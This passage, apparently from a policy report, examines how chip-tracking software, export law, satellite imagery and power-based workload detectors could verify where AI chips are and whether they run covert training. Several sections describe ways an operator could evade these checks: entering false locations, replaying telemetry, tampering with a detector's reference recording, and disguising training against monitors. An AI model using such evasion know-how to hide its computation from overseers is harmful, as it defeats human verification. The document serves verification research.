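Most of this helps an operator find failing parts early. An outsider would care more about the inventory, which includes serial numbers, and about when each node last made contact.

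The agent can read this information but can't change anything, so Nvidia can't use it to switch off a chip found in the wrong country. When Nvidia disclosed the software in December 2025, it also said that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what the agent sends.

Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to check chips' identity, but only for Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Once a day or on demand, an Nvidia server compares a signed statement from the chip with the expected values. At the hypothetical site, the service could list all 100,000 H100s but couldn't attest any of them. The operator controls the servers and has the agent's code, so it could probably run an altered agent that kept listing H100s after they had been removed. Faking a Blackwell chip would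 be harder because the operator would need the key inside it.

### Measured and typed locations

Fleet Intelligence can display a location that nobody has measured. Operators sort their nodes into "compute zones", each meant to represent a region or a data centre. NVIDIA's *Grouping and Tagging* explains that the zone comes from the agent's settings, which the operator controls, and that users can edit the zone's GPS coordinates. This is enough for an honest company to find its own servers, but a dishonest company could ship a rack to another country and leave the coordinates unchanged.

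Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software may also be able to measure location from reply times, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. Nvidia had not formally confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, through version 1.9, list no such timing check, although Nvidia could run one on its own servers without announcing it.

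The kind of location an auditor receives matters. Without a strict limit on reply time, a Blackwell chip in Shenzhen could send its daily statement through a server in Kuala Lumpur, and the dashboard would show a genuine chip but wrongly place it in Kuala Lumpur.

Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. An auditor can use the signature to check that nobody has edited the report, and can compare the serial numbers in it with Nvidia's sales records. A signed report can still contain a false location if the customer entered one before the report was made.

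Some smaller features and faults also affect audits. Before version 1.3, the service showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, which an inspector could easily have mistaken for copied labels. Version 1.7 lets customers automatically remove machines that have been offline for some time, but it logs the removals and still includes the machines in inventory reports. Customers choose how long the service keeps their data. The default is 365 days, so an investigation that starts two years after a theft may find no record of it.

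Nvidia runs the cloud service that receives the data, but accounts differ on what the company can see. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can see whether its chips appear in forbidden regions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Customers who use only the agent's offline mode, which saves data to local files, send Nvidia nothing.

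### From an option to a condition of business

Nvidia first presented the software as optional. Jacobs thought it was unlikely to stop smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026.

The first reported requirement to enrol came in November 2026. It applied to cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings a public endorsement and preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that enrolment was still voluntary elsewhere. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would also have to join.

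On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes Nvidia as saying the software lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products" when BIS audits them. On this wording, customers produce the evidence and show it to BIS, rather than BIS accessing the data or taking measurements itself.

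Nvidia's announcement did not tell neoclouds when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it would cover or what would happen if they refused, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no penalties or enforcement procedures. Nvidia did say it would keep checking chips at customers' sites after shipment, which will be necessary if its software only repeats what a customer has typed.

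Nvidia's main means of enforcement is presumably to refuse further sales. That threat could be serious for a growing cloud company, but not for one that already has all the chips it wants. It may also be less effective in Southeast Asia for now. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after the US remote-access rule of November 2026.

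### How many chips it covers

Nvidia said on 30 November that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs in the field, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The table compares this figure, rounded to 100,000, with other quantities.

| Compared with | Size | 100,000 GPUs as a share |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute (Epoch AI) | More than 15 million H100-equivalents | Under 0.7% if all are H100s; under 1.7% if all are GB200 chips |
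| Chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025 (Epoch AI's medians) | 449,000 | 22% |
| Colossus 1 | More than 220,000 GPUs | Under 46% |
| Solstice, a planned US government supercomputer | 100,000 Blackwell GPUs | 100% |

Epoch AI's world total also includes Google's TPUs and other chips that Fleet Intelligence can't monitor, so it covers a somewhat higher share of Nvidia's own chips. Even so, Fleet Intelligence's reported coverage equals the number of GPUs in a single machine, Solstice, which NVIDIA (2025) announced for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago.

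The requirement for neoclouds should raise the number of enrolled chips, but that number is a poor measure of progress against smuggling. Enrolling 100,000 GPUs in well-known European data centres would reveal less about diversion than enrolling 5,000 at small companies in Malaysia. Nvidia hasn't said how many of the 100,000 chips already enrolled are outside the US, how many can produce signed statements about themselves, or how many have a measured location.

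In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips, and of others in its data centres, for security. This suggests that a company can track a very large number of chips in daily operation. Google may do this without timing signals, the method researchers propose, because an owner with good records can look up a chip's rack. Google also has an easier job than an export-control agency such as BIS. It owns the chips and controls the buildings, so it mainly has to guard against thieves and careless staff, while BIS has to worry that the owner is lying. Outsiders can't use Google's tracking data as evidence unless Google shares it.

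### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House version. The bill covered AI chips under US export control and computers containing them. Within 180 days of becoming law, it would have required these products to have a way of verifying their location before they were exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

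The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026, reportedly by 42 votes to none. In the provisions Rehman quotes, Commerce would still have to require a "chip security mechanism", but this could now be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The options include on-site audits, attestations and location signals. Commerce would decide which to require, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments.

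| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Location verification | One or more of several mechanisms, including audits |
| Deadline for Commerce to require it | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Techniques | Feasible and appropriate on the day of enactment | Feasible and appropriate on the day of enactment |

The committee's version also requires the mechanism, as far as practicable, to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". Commerce could meet this requirement with frequent location checks on every chip or, less convincingly, with an announced visit once a year. The Act's effect on smuggling therefore depends mostly on a decision Commerce has not yet made.

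Under the 2025 bill, licensed exporters would have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, that someone else was using it, or that someone had tampered with it. This duty would work best alongside regular checks, because an exporter that never checks on its chips will rarely obtain such information.

The same bill would have allowed Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and to demand the information it needed to do so. This record would have been similar to the chip registry that CNAS proposed in 2023, but would also have included the current user. The bill made the record optional, so Commerce could have enforced the location requirement without building a registry.

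Commerce, working with the Defense Department, would also have had a year to study whether chips needed further safeguards. The study matters because Commerce could at first have required only techniques that were feasible on the day the Act became law. It would have needed a later opportunity to require more, such as keys that are harder to extract.

#### What the changes would cost or save

Rehman objects to the longer deadline and assumes that the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) pressed for it. If the President signed the Act at the end of December 2026, the 2025 version would take effect by about the end of June 2027 and the committee's version by the end of December 2027. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 was 280,000 smuggled chips. At that rate, another 140,000 would reach China during the extra six months. The Act wouldn't stop all of them under either deadline, and Commerce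 can act sooner because the year is a maximum.

Chipmakers stand to gain from the wider choice of mechanisms, because a company whose chips couldn't sign location messages could submit to audits instead of redesigning its chips. BIS could also require audits at sites with no internet connection and location signals at other sites. But a cheap, weak mechanism might satisfy the law, and the companies that have to pay will argue for it.

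Fleet Intelligence might qualify, since the committee's definition includes software. Commerce would have to decide whether a location the customer entered counts as reliable verification, though it would be odd to accept one. The case for accepting a measured location for a Blackwell chip with a valid signature would be much stronger, at least at sites far from a restricted country.

### The dispute over the bill

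Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, argued in 2025 that the necessary technology was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its products. The SIA considers the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster may be thinking of what the chips can do, while the SIA may be thinking of the work of supporting location checks at thousands of customers' sites.

Nvidia's own decisions have since weakened the argument that location verification is infeasible. Nvidia requires every neocloud outside the US to verify the identity and location of its chips, so it can hardly maintain that no exporter could do so. It can still object that a law would be less flexible than a contract, or would give the government too much control over chip design. But Nvidia has not disclosed how Fleet Intelligence determines a chip's location, so for now the product is stronger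 evidence that companies can deploy monitoring software widely than that they can locate chips reliably.

In 2025, China raised a different objection, the risk of backdoors and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had either and opposed adding them. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", it said, as quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025). The newsletter noted that the bill would require location verification but not kill switches. It also reported that some technology policy experts expected customers to object on privacy grounds and feared that tracking could lead to more intrusive controls on the chips.

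Those critics can point to the planned study of further safeguards, which might recommend such controls. But a study would not itself impose a kill switch, and Commerce could answer much of the concern by ruling one out in its regulations. Buyers in third countries may be harder to reassure than Congress, because they have to trust the next administration's rules as well as the present ones, and a Chinese supplier can offer them chips that no US agency will ask about.

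Supporters in Congress see the bill as a basic precaution. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants any chip that leaves the country to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The committee's version would not guarantee that, because if Commerce chose audits, chips could leave without a tag. Officials would then learn which country the chips were in only when somebody visited.

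### Not yet law on 3 December 2026

Congressional leaders planned to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill. The House approved its version of that bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with a text from the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

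Negotiators from both chambers then worked on a combined defence bill. By 3 December they needed only the consent of Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills to restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland's sources said the three bills had barely changed and expected the combined bill to appear within days. Neither chamber had voted on it.

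Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act had a good chance of becoming law. But the White House usually lobbies for final changes at this stage. With White House support, Nvidia had led a successful campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given US buyers priority in buying AI chips, from the previous year's bill. Nvidia was in a much weaker position in December 2026. Its chief executive was answering senators' questions about smuggling on the day Scott gave his approval.

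### Chips that neither measure reaches

The table shows how Nvidia's requirement and the committee's version of the Act would probably apply to different chips. The entries are inferences from Nvidia's announcement and the bill's wording.

| Chips | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| New Nvidia chips at a Malaysian neocloud | Yes | Yes |
| New Nvidia chips that Microsoft installs in Norway | No | Yes |
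| New Google TPUs in a Google data centre abroad | No | Yes, if they fall under export control |
| Chips installed abroad before the rules begin | Unclear | Probably not, until someone resells or moves them |
| Chips already smuggled into China | No | No practical effect |
| Huawei chips made and used in China | No | No |
| Any chips in a US data centre | No | No |

The Act would leave a large gap for chips already abroad, because it would apply only to products that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a country. A server that has stood in the same rack in Johor since 2025 would probably need no safeguard. In its remote-access rule, BIS treats the arrival of some new tenants as a transfer, even though the chips don't move. If Commerce read the Act the same way, a new Chinese customer could bring an old server under it, but operators would dispute that reading.

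Chips in the US are a larger gap for anyone who wants to track frontier training. Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, has more than twice as many GPUs as Fleet Intelligence reportedly covered in November 2026. Its owner could install the software voluntarily, but Nvidia's new requirement doesn't oblige it to. The Act wouldn't either, because Congress designed it to keep American chips out of China, and these chips haven't been exported. A foreign government that wanted to know whether American developers had paused their training runs would get no data from either measure.

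## Observing data centres from outside

A foreign government with no data from the chips in a Memphis data centre can still buy satellite images of the buildings that house them. A large site needs a big power connection and, because accelerators turn almost all of their electricity into heat, a lot of cooling equipment. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, where analysts can find and measure it without the owner's help.

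Epoch AI observes data centres from outside to maintain a public database. The database started in November 2025 with 13 US sites and about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later it listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power available to servers and network equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

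### Finding a site

The search usually begins with text, such as a company announcement, a local news story or a post on social media. The source may name only a town or county, so analysts look through images of the area. When Epoch AI's staff read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

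From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse. Analysts tell the two apart by the rectangular cooling units with fans on top, the rows of diesel generators for backup power and the electrical substation nearby. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show fans, but they are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To count fans, analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less. They sometimes also use drones, some with thermal cameras, to identify equipment and check whether a site is running.

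Permits add details that a photograph can't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so US data centres normally need an air quality permit, and the application may list the number and size of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power, but it increasingly falls short at the largest AI sites. Companies may change the plans described in a permit, and many governments don't publish permits. Grid operators sometimes announce large new connections too.

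In China, Epoch AI has had to rely more on images and official statements. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia from the start of land clearing in October 2023. The analysts judged that buildings were operating when they saw the coloured blur of moving fans, water vapour above cooling towers or parked cars. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database in September 2026 were Chinese, according to its *AI data centers*. Globaïa's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to a lack of Chinese construction. The US government therefore has little public evidence for checking on data centres in China, where such evidence would be most useful.

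### From cooling units to chips

Colossus 2 in Memphis shows how analysts estimate the number of chips in a data centre from a photograph. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that builders began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025. An image from 8 September showed 121 air-cooled chillers, boxes with fans that carry heat away from the building. Epoch AI has compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, size and number of fans. It estimated that these chillers could support about 200 MW.

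The general formula is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Analysts calculate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power per chip, including each chip's share of the power used by the servers and network.

By 19 October, the site's gas turbines appeared to be connected, and Epoch AI concluded that the first cluster was running. SpaceX later disclosed in a stock-market filing that this cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to cover only the GPU servers and adds 14% for other IT equipment, which gives 239 MW, or about 2.2 kW per chip. An analyst with only the September image and the correct power per chip would have estimated 92,000 chips, 16% too low.

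An estimate with that much error can still expose a large exaggeration. In January 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling at the site. By late November, Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT power had reached 1,246 MW.

Power alone is a poor guide to compute because some chips do much more work per watt than others. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 and Horinger with those in its *Colossus 1* and *Google Omaha*.

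| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, March 2025 | 278 MW | 200,000 | about 720 |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 | about 1,160 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | about 840 |
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | about 480 |

At these ratios, an unknown site with 200 MW could have between 95,000 and 233,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI usually narrows this range by looking at which chips the owner was buying at the time, and it assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. This works well enough for Google or Microsoft, but an undeclared site has no known owner, so the analyst can't use purchase estimates.

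### The size of the error

In March 2025, Colossus 1 had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. Epoch AI puts its IT power at 278 MW, or 1.39 kW per chip. Rounding this up to 300 MW gives a convenient 1.5 kW:

300 MW / 1.5 kW = 200,000 chips

If an analyst misjudged the power by 10%, or 30 MW, the count would be wrong by 20,000 chips. That is more than 13 times the roughly 1,480 chips that a cluster of this size would have away for repair, given the failure rate and 30-day absence assumed for the hypothetical site.

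Epoch AI calculates that its estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with 200,000 chips, that means an estimate between about 143,000 and 280,000. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with another estimate, the model gave between 77% and 118% of the other value, but some of this data had been used to adjust the model. The estimates agreed much more closely for a Google building in Omaha, where seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, implied 210.5 MW of cooling, and the flow of cooling water stated in a permit implied about 212 MW.

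The biggest mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, so the model can't estimate them, although one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Other researchers may also find the measurements hard to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

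Several sources together give a better estimate than one. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Electricity meters would help, but large AI sites typically draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average, so a lower reading could mean either that the owner had removed chips or that chips were idle.

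Cooling equipment can also change while the chips stay in place. In September 2025, Colossus 1's owner removed some chillers and added cooling towers, and Epoch AI cut its estimate from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000. In November the estimate returned to 276,000. The chips had probably stayed in their racks throughout. Someone could also move 5,000 of the site's chips to a covert data centre without changing the cooling equipment. Satellite images can reveal a large undeclared site, but an inspector looking for a few hundred or even a few thousand missing chips therefore has to go inside.

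### Owners and users

Outside observation reveals even less about who uses a site. Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1 in May 2026. Epoch AI examined an image from 15 June and found no major changes since February, although there were new solar panels next to the building. Epoch AI knew about the new user because Anthropic had announced the deal.

Without such an announcement, analysts often have to guess. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, and it names no user for Horinger. Epoch acknowledges that even after a perfect analysis of a building, it may not know which company rents the chips or what share of them. Permits may identify the building's owner, but someone else may own the chips. Moving fans show that the chips are running, but not whether they are being used for training or inference.

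### How small a site can escape notice

More than half of the world's AI compute is missing from Epoch AI's database, but most of it may not be secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. However, it also expects to miss many sites below 100 MW. A site just under that level could hold more than 60,000 H100s, assuming 1.5 kW per chip.

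Governments have better satellites and can search for sites that never appeared in the news. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rates how useful various methods would be for checking another country's declarations. The table gives the ratings by cluster size in H100-equivalents.

| Method | 10,000 or more | 1,000 | 16 to 100 |
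|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| Monitoring electricity | Very useful | Not useful | Not useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

These ratings are judgements, with no probabilities attached. They also show a large gap in the proposed agreement, which would ban clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings. Satellites are rated only somewhat useful at 1,000 H100-equivalents, but by the same paper's estimate, a cluster of that size could reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 operations for a training run in about 12 days.

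Scher and colleagues rely heavily on power supply to detect larger sites. A big data centre needs transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Its builders could bury the lines, but this would take a long time and the digging would be visible. An operator could also hide chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter.

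Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic because they expect a cheating state to train across many small sites. They add that computing performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, matching the performance of 5,000 H100s, which need 6 MW, would take only about 2.3 MW two years later. They also doubt that cooling would reveal a small site, since a state could probably hide how its cooling differs from an ordinary data centre's. As an example of off-grid power, they cite the US Navy's 100 or more reactors, which each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

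The main disagreement is about how finely a developer can divide a training run among sites. Satellites and power data remain very useful if each site needs 10,000 chips or more, but lose much of their value if a few thousand are enough.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers it difficult for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents to escape notice, but doesn't rule it out. It uses production figures instead of images to set a rough upper limit on how many chips could go unnoticed. Of 20.2 million chips produced, it traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and it expects that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This limit is loose, since a million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000 or 200 sites of 5,000.

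*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether underwater data centres could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds them technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Satellite images, especially combined with supply-chain records, would probably reveal the marine construction. A finished site would be much harder to find, though maintenance visits might give it away. Countries could also place underwater microphones in likely areas to detect one. A disused mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention.

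Colossus 1 shows how quickly a developer can convert an existing building. Work on a former Electrolux building started in April 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that it held 100,000 H100-equivalents by early September. The owner didn't try to hide it. A covert site would have to conceal cooling for well over 100 MW, but its operator could do without backup generators if it accepted that a power cut would interrupt training. The operator also wouldn't apply for a public permit, so analysts would be missing two of the signs they normally use.

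None of these studies gives the odds of detection. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that the smallest detectable site depends on what intelligence agencies can do by combining all their methods, which is hard to judge from public information. Spreading chips out makes each site harder to see but gives investigators more sites to find. If a state runs 20 small sites and investigators have an independent 5% chance of finding each one in a year, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the chance per site is 1%, the total falls to 18%.

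### Staff and intelligence agencies

Every extra site also needs technicians, suppliers and guards, any of whom might reveal its existence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement and gives more weight to whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, though it calls the effectiveness of all three unclear. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and the success of interviews depends on how well those people can lie.

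Scher and colleagues are more confident about whistleblowers because they assume that states would sign such an agreement only if many people were worried about AI, in which case some staff at a secret site would be worried too. This is plausible, but a government could select staff who see the project as a patriotic duty, or threaten those who speak out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, which would reduce the risk to informants but not remove it.

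Intelligence agencies can also look for the people and companies likely to run a covert project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using financial records to spot chip rentals and hiring, and running sting operations to catch researchers or chip owners willing to take part. It predicts that covert projects will be harder to find than past programmes for weapons of mass destruction, because chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

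An informant can provide details that photographs don't show, such as the name of the company using the chips or the address of an ordinary-looking warehouse that holds them. Other governments may still have trouble acting on this information. An agency could expose its source by revealing how it learned of a site, but if it keeps this secret, other governments have to take its word. Scher and colleagues propose using such leads to choose sites for physical inspection, where inspectors can check whether the building contains AI chips.

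## Evidence of what the chips are computing

An inspector who finds AI chips in a building still has to work out what they are being used for. The same chips can train a model, run a chatbot, run small research experiments or sit idle. Scheduling software can switch them between these uses without anyone touching the hardware. An operator might use some chips for training at night, when fewer people use its chatbot, and switch them back to the chatbot in the morning.

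Training and inference normally draw power in different patterns. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power demands of AI, describes training as running thousands of accelerators near their rated power for days to months, and inference as drawing power irregularly. But an operator can change either pattern to hide what a site is doing, so a verifier has to know how much computing the site could have done and check what the operator claims it did.

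### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the two. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation:

unexplained remainder = available chip-hours − verified workloads − documented downtime

Suppose the verifier checks 64 million chip-hours of work this way over a 30-day month at the hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s. The operator has repair records for another 5% of the site's chip-hours, which is consistent with Microsoft's report that 95% of nodes are in service.

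| | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 720 hours) | 72.0 million | 100% |
| Verified workloads | 64.0 million | 88.9% |
| Documented downtime | 3.6 million | 5.0% |
| Unexplained remainder | 4.4 million | 6.1% |

To compare the remainder with a training threshold, the verifier converts it into operations. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit speed, this gives

4.4 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

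That is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but a second such month would take the total above it. The result also depends on how efficient a hidden run could be. At 50% of the chip's 8-bit speed, the same 4.4 million chip-hours would yield about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in one month. A cautious verifier has to assume the higher figure and add up the remainders of all the sites that could have worked together.

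At lower thresholds, hardly any chip time can go unexplained. At the slower rate, 10^24 operations take about 700,000 chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for 99% of the site's chip-hours that month to rule out a run of that size. The documented downtime alone is five times what such a run needs, so false repair entries would be an obvious way to hide one.

### Scheduler and billing logs

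The register would start from the scheduler's log of which jobs ran on which nodes and, for rented chips, the provider's bills. Both are ready to use, but an operator can label a training run "inference", and a tenant can split a run between several providers. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that catching this depends on whether each provider can recognise training on its own machines. The logs are best treated as claims to test with other methods.

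### Recognising training from a chip's power use

Each training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes some data. The backward pass then calculates how to correct the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), and the update applies those corrections. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and the update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so power use briefly dips. Researchers have tried several ways to detect this pattern.

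Rahman and Tajdari built a program to distinguish AI training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They trained it on 1,404 runs from nine GPU models, in machines with up to eight GPUs. It was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. At that rate, one round of checks on 100,000 chips that were all serving users would raise about 3,000 false alarms.

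They then spent five rounds trying to beat their own detector with 20 families of tricks. In one, they placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measurement windows, so that training filled less than half of either. When they tested the improved detector on a family it had not seen, it caught 92.2% of the training on average. Its worst result was 43%, when an attacker who had studied an earlier version of the detector mixed small updates with a lot of inference. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to disguise, and the detector caught at least 99.6% of it.

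All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software could replay readings from an earlier inference job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training. The detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had not been trained on them. The fourth combined inference with updates to a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), and the detector caught it only 48–88% of the time until they added a rule that looked for the dip in current during the update. The disguises also slowed training by 28%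 to 69%.

A detector that learns what training looks like may miss a form of training it has never seen. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a monitor that learned only what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training that he had hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

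The weak point of this approach is the reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the operator's chip. Kimpson slipped 18 five-second windows of training into a recording of 340 windows of declared work, about a minute and a half in half an hour. The monitor then missed the best-hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still detected undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the sabotage. Kimpson advises verifiers to watch the recording being made and to test the monitor with work that closely resembles the declared work. The monitor also reacts to any undeclared job, including ordinary scientific computing, so an alarm does not prove that training took place.

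### Measuring a whole site

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and a verifier may have only one meter on the building's power supply. About once a second, the chips in a large run all compute intensively and then all exchange data, so the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this pattern in the building's power. Because the pace drifts, they used a method from submarine tracking that follows a tone through noise as its frequency changes. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough.

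The results come from simulated power data, not measurements at a real site. The method found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings. At that rate, an honest site would still set off about three false alarms a day. Of eight ways to hide a run, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step worked well. This hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small training tests, it also took 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues did not model a battery large enough to smooth out the building's power use entirely, which they say would erase the signal.

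| Test | What it measured | Setting | Detection without disguise | Detection with the most effective disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs | 98.2% accuracy | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, with an outside probe | One H200, 17 models | 97% accuracy | 48–88%; at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current, compared with declared work | One H200, one small model | At least 99.9% | 100%, but the disguises weren't designed to beat this monitor |
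| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | Simulation | At least 96% | At least 87% of runs within a day |

All four tests included attempts to hide what the chips were computing, which makes their results more useful than accuracy figures measured only on honest operators. But the researchers designed both the disguises and the detectors, and a government with a large budget might find better disguises.

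Compute accounting also requires estimating how much hidden work is possible, and power measurements are much worse for this. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an Nvidia A100 used between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending on the number format and the values it multiplied. An operator can do its declared work in the most energy-efficient way and use the energy it saves for hidden work, without raising the total on the meter.

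Hidden work is measured here as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. In a real test, the hidden work amounted to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The worst-case calculation puts the limit at 1.16, which exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a faster format. If the verifier also re-runs the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, the limit falls to 0.34, but no outside sensor can yet provide the clock speed. The lowest limit, 0.059, requires further assumptions about what the operator is hiding. If the hypothetical site behaved like one big A100, even 0.059 of its monthly capacity would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, enough to cross the EU's threshold.

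### Network taps and connection limits

Chips that train together exchange far more data than chips that serve text. Devices on the cables connecting the chips could copy this traffic and compare it with the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists both the devices and the analysis as unsolved problems, and says the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips.

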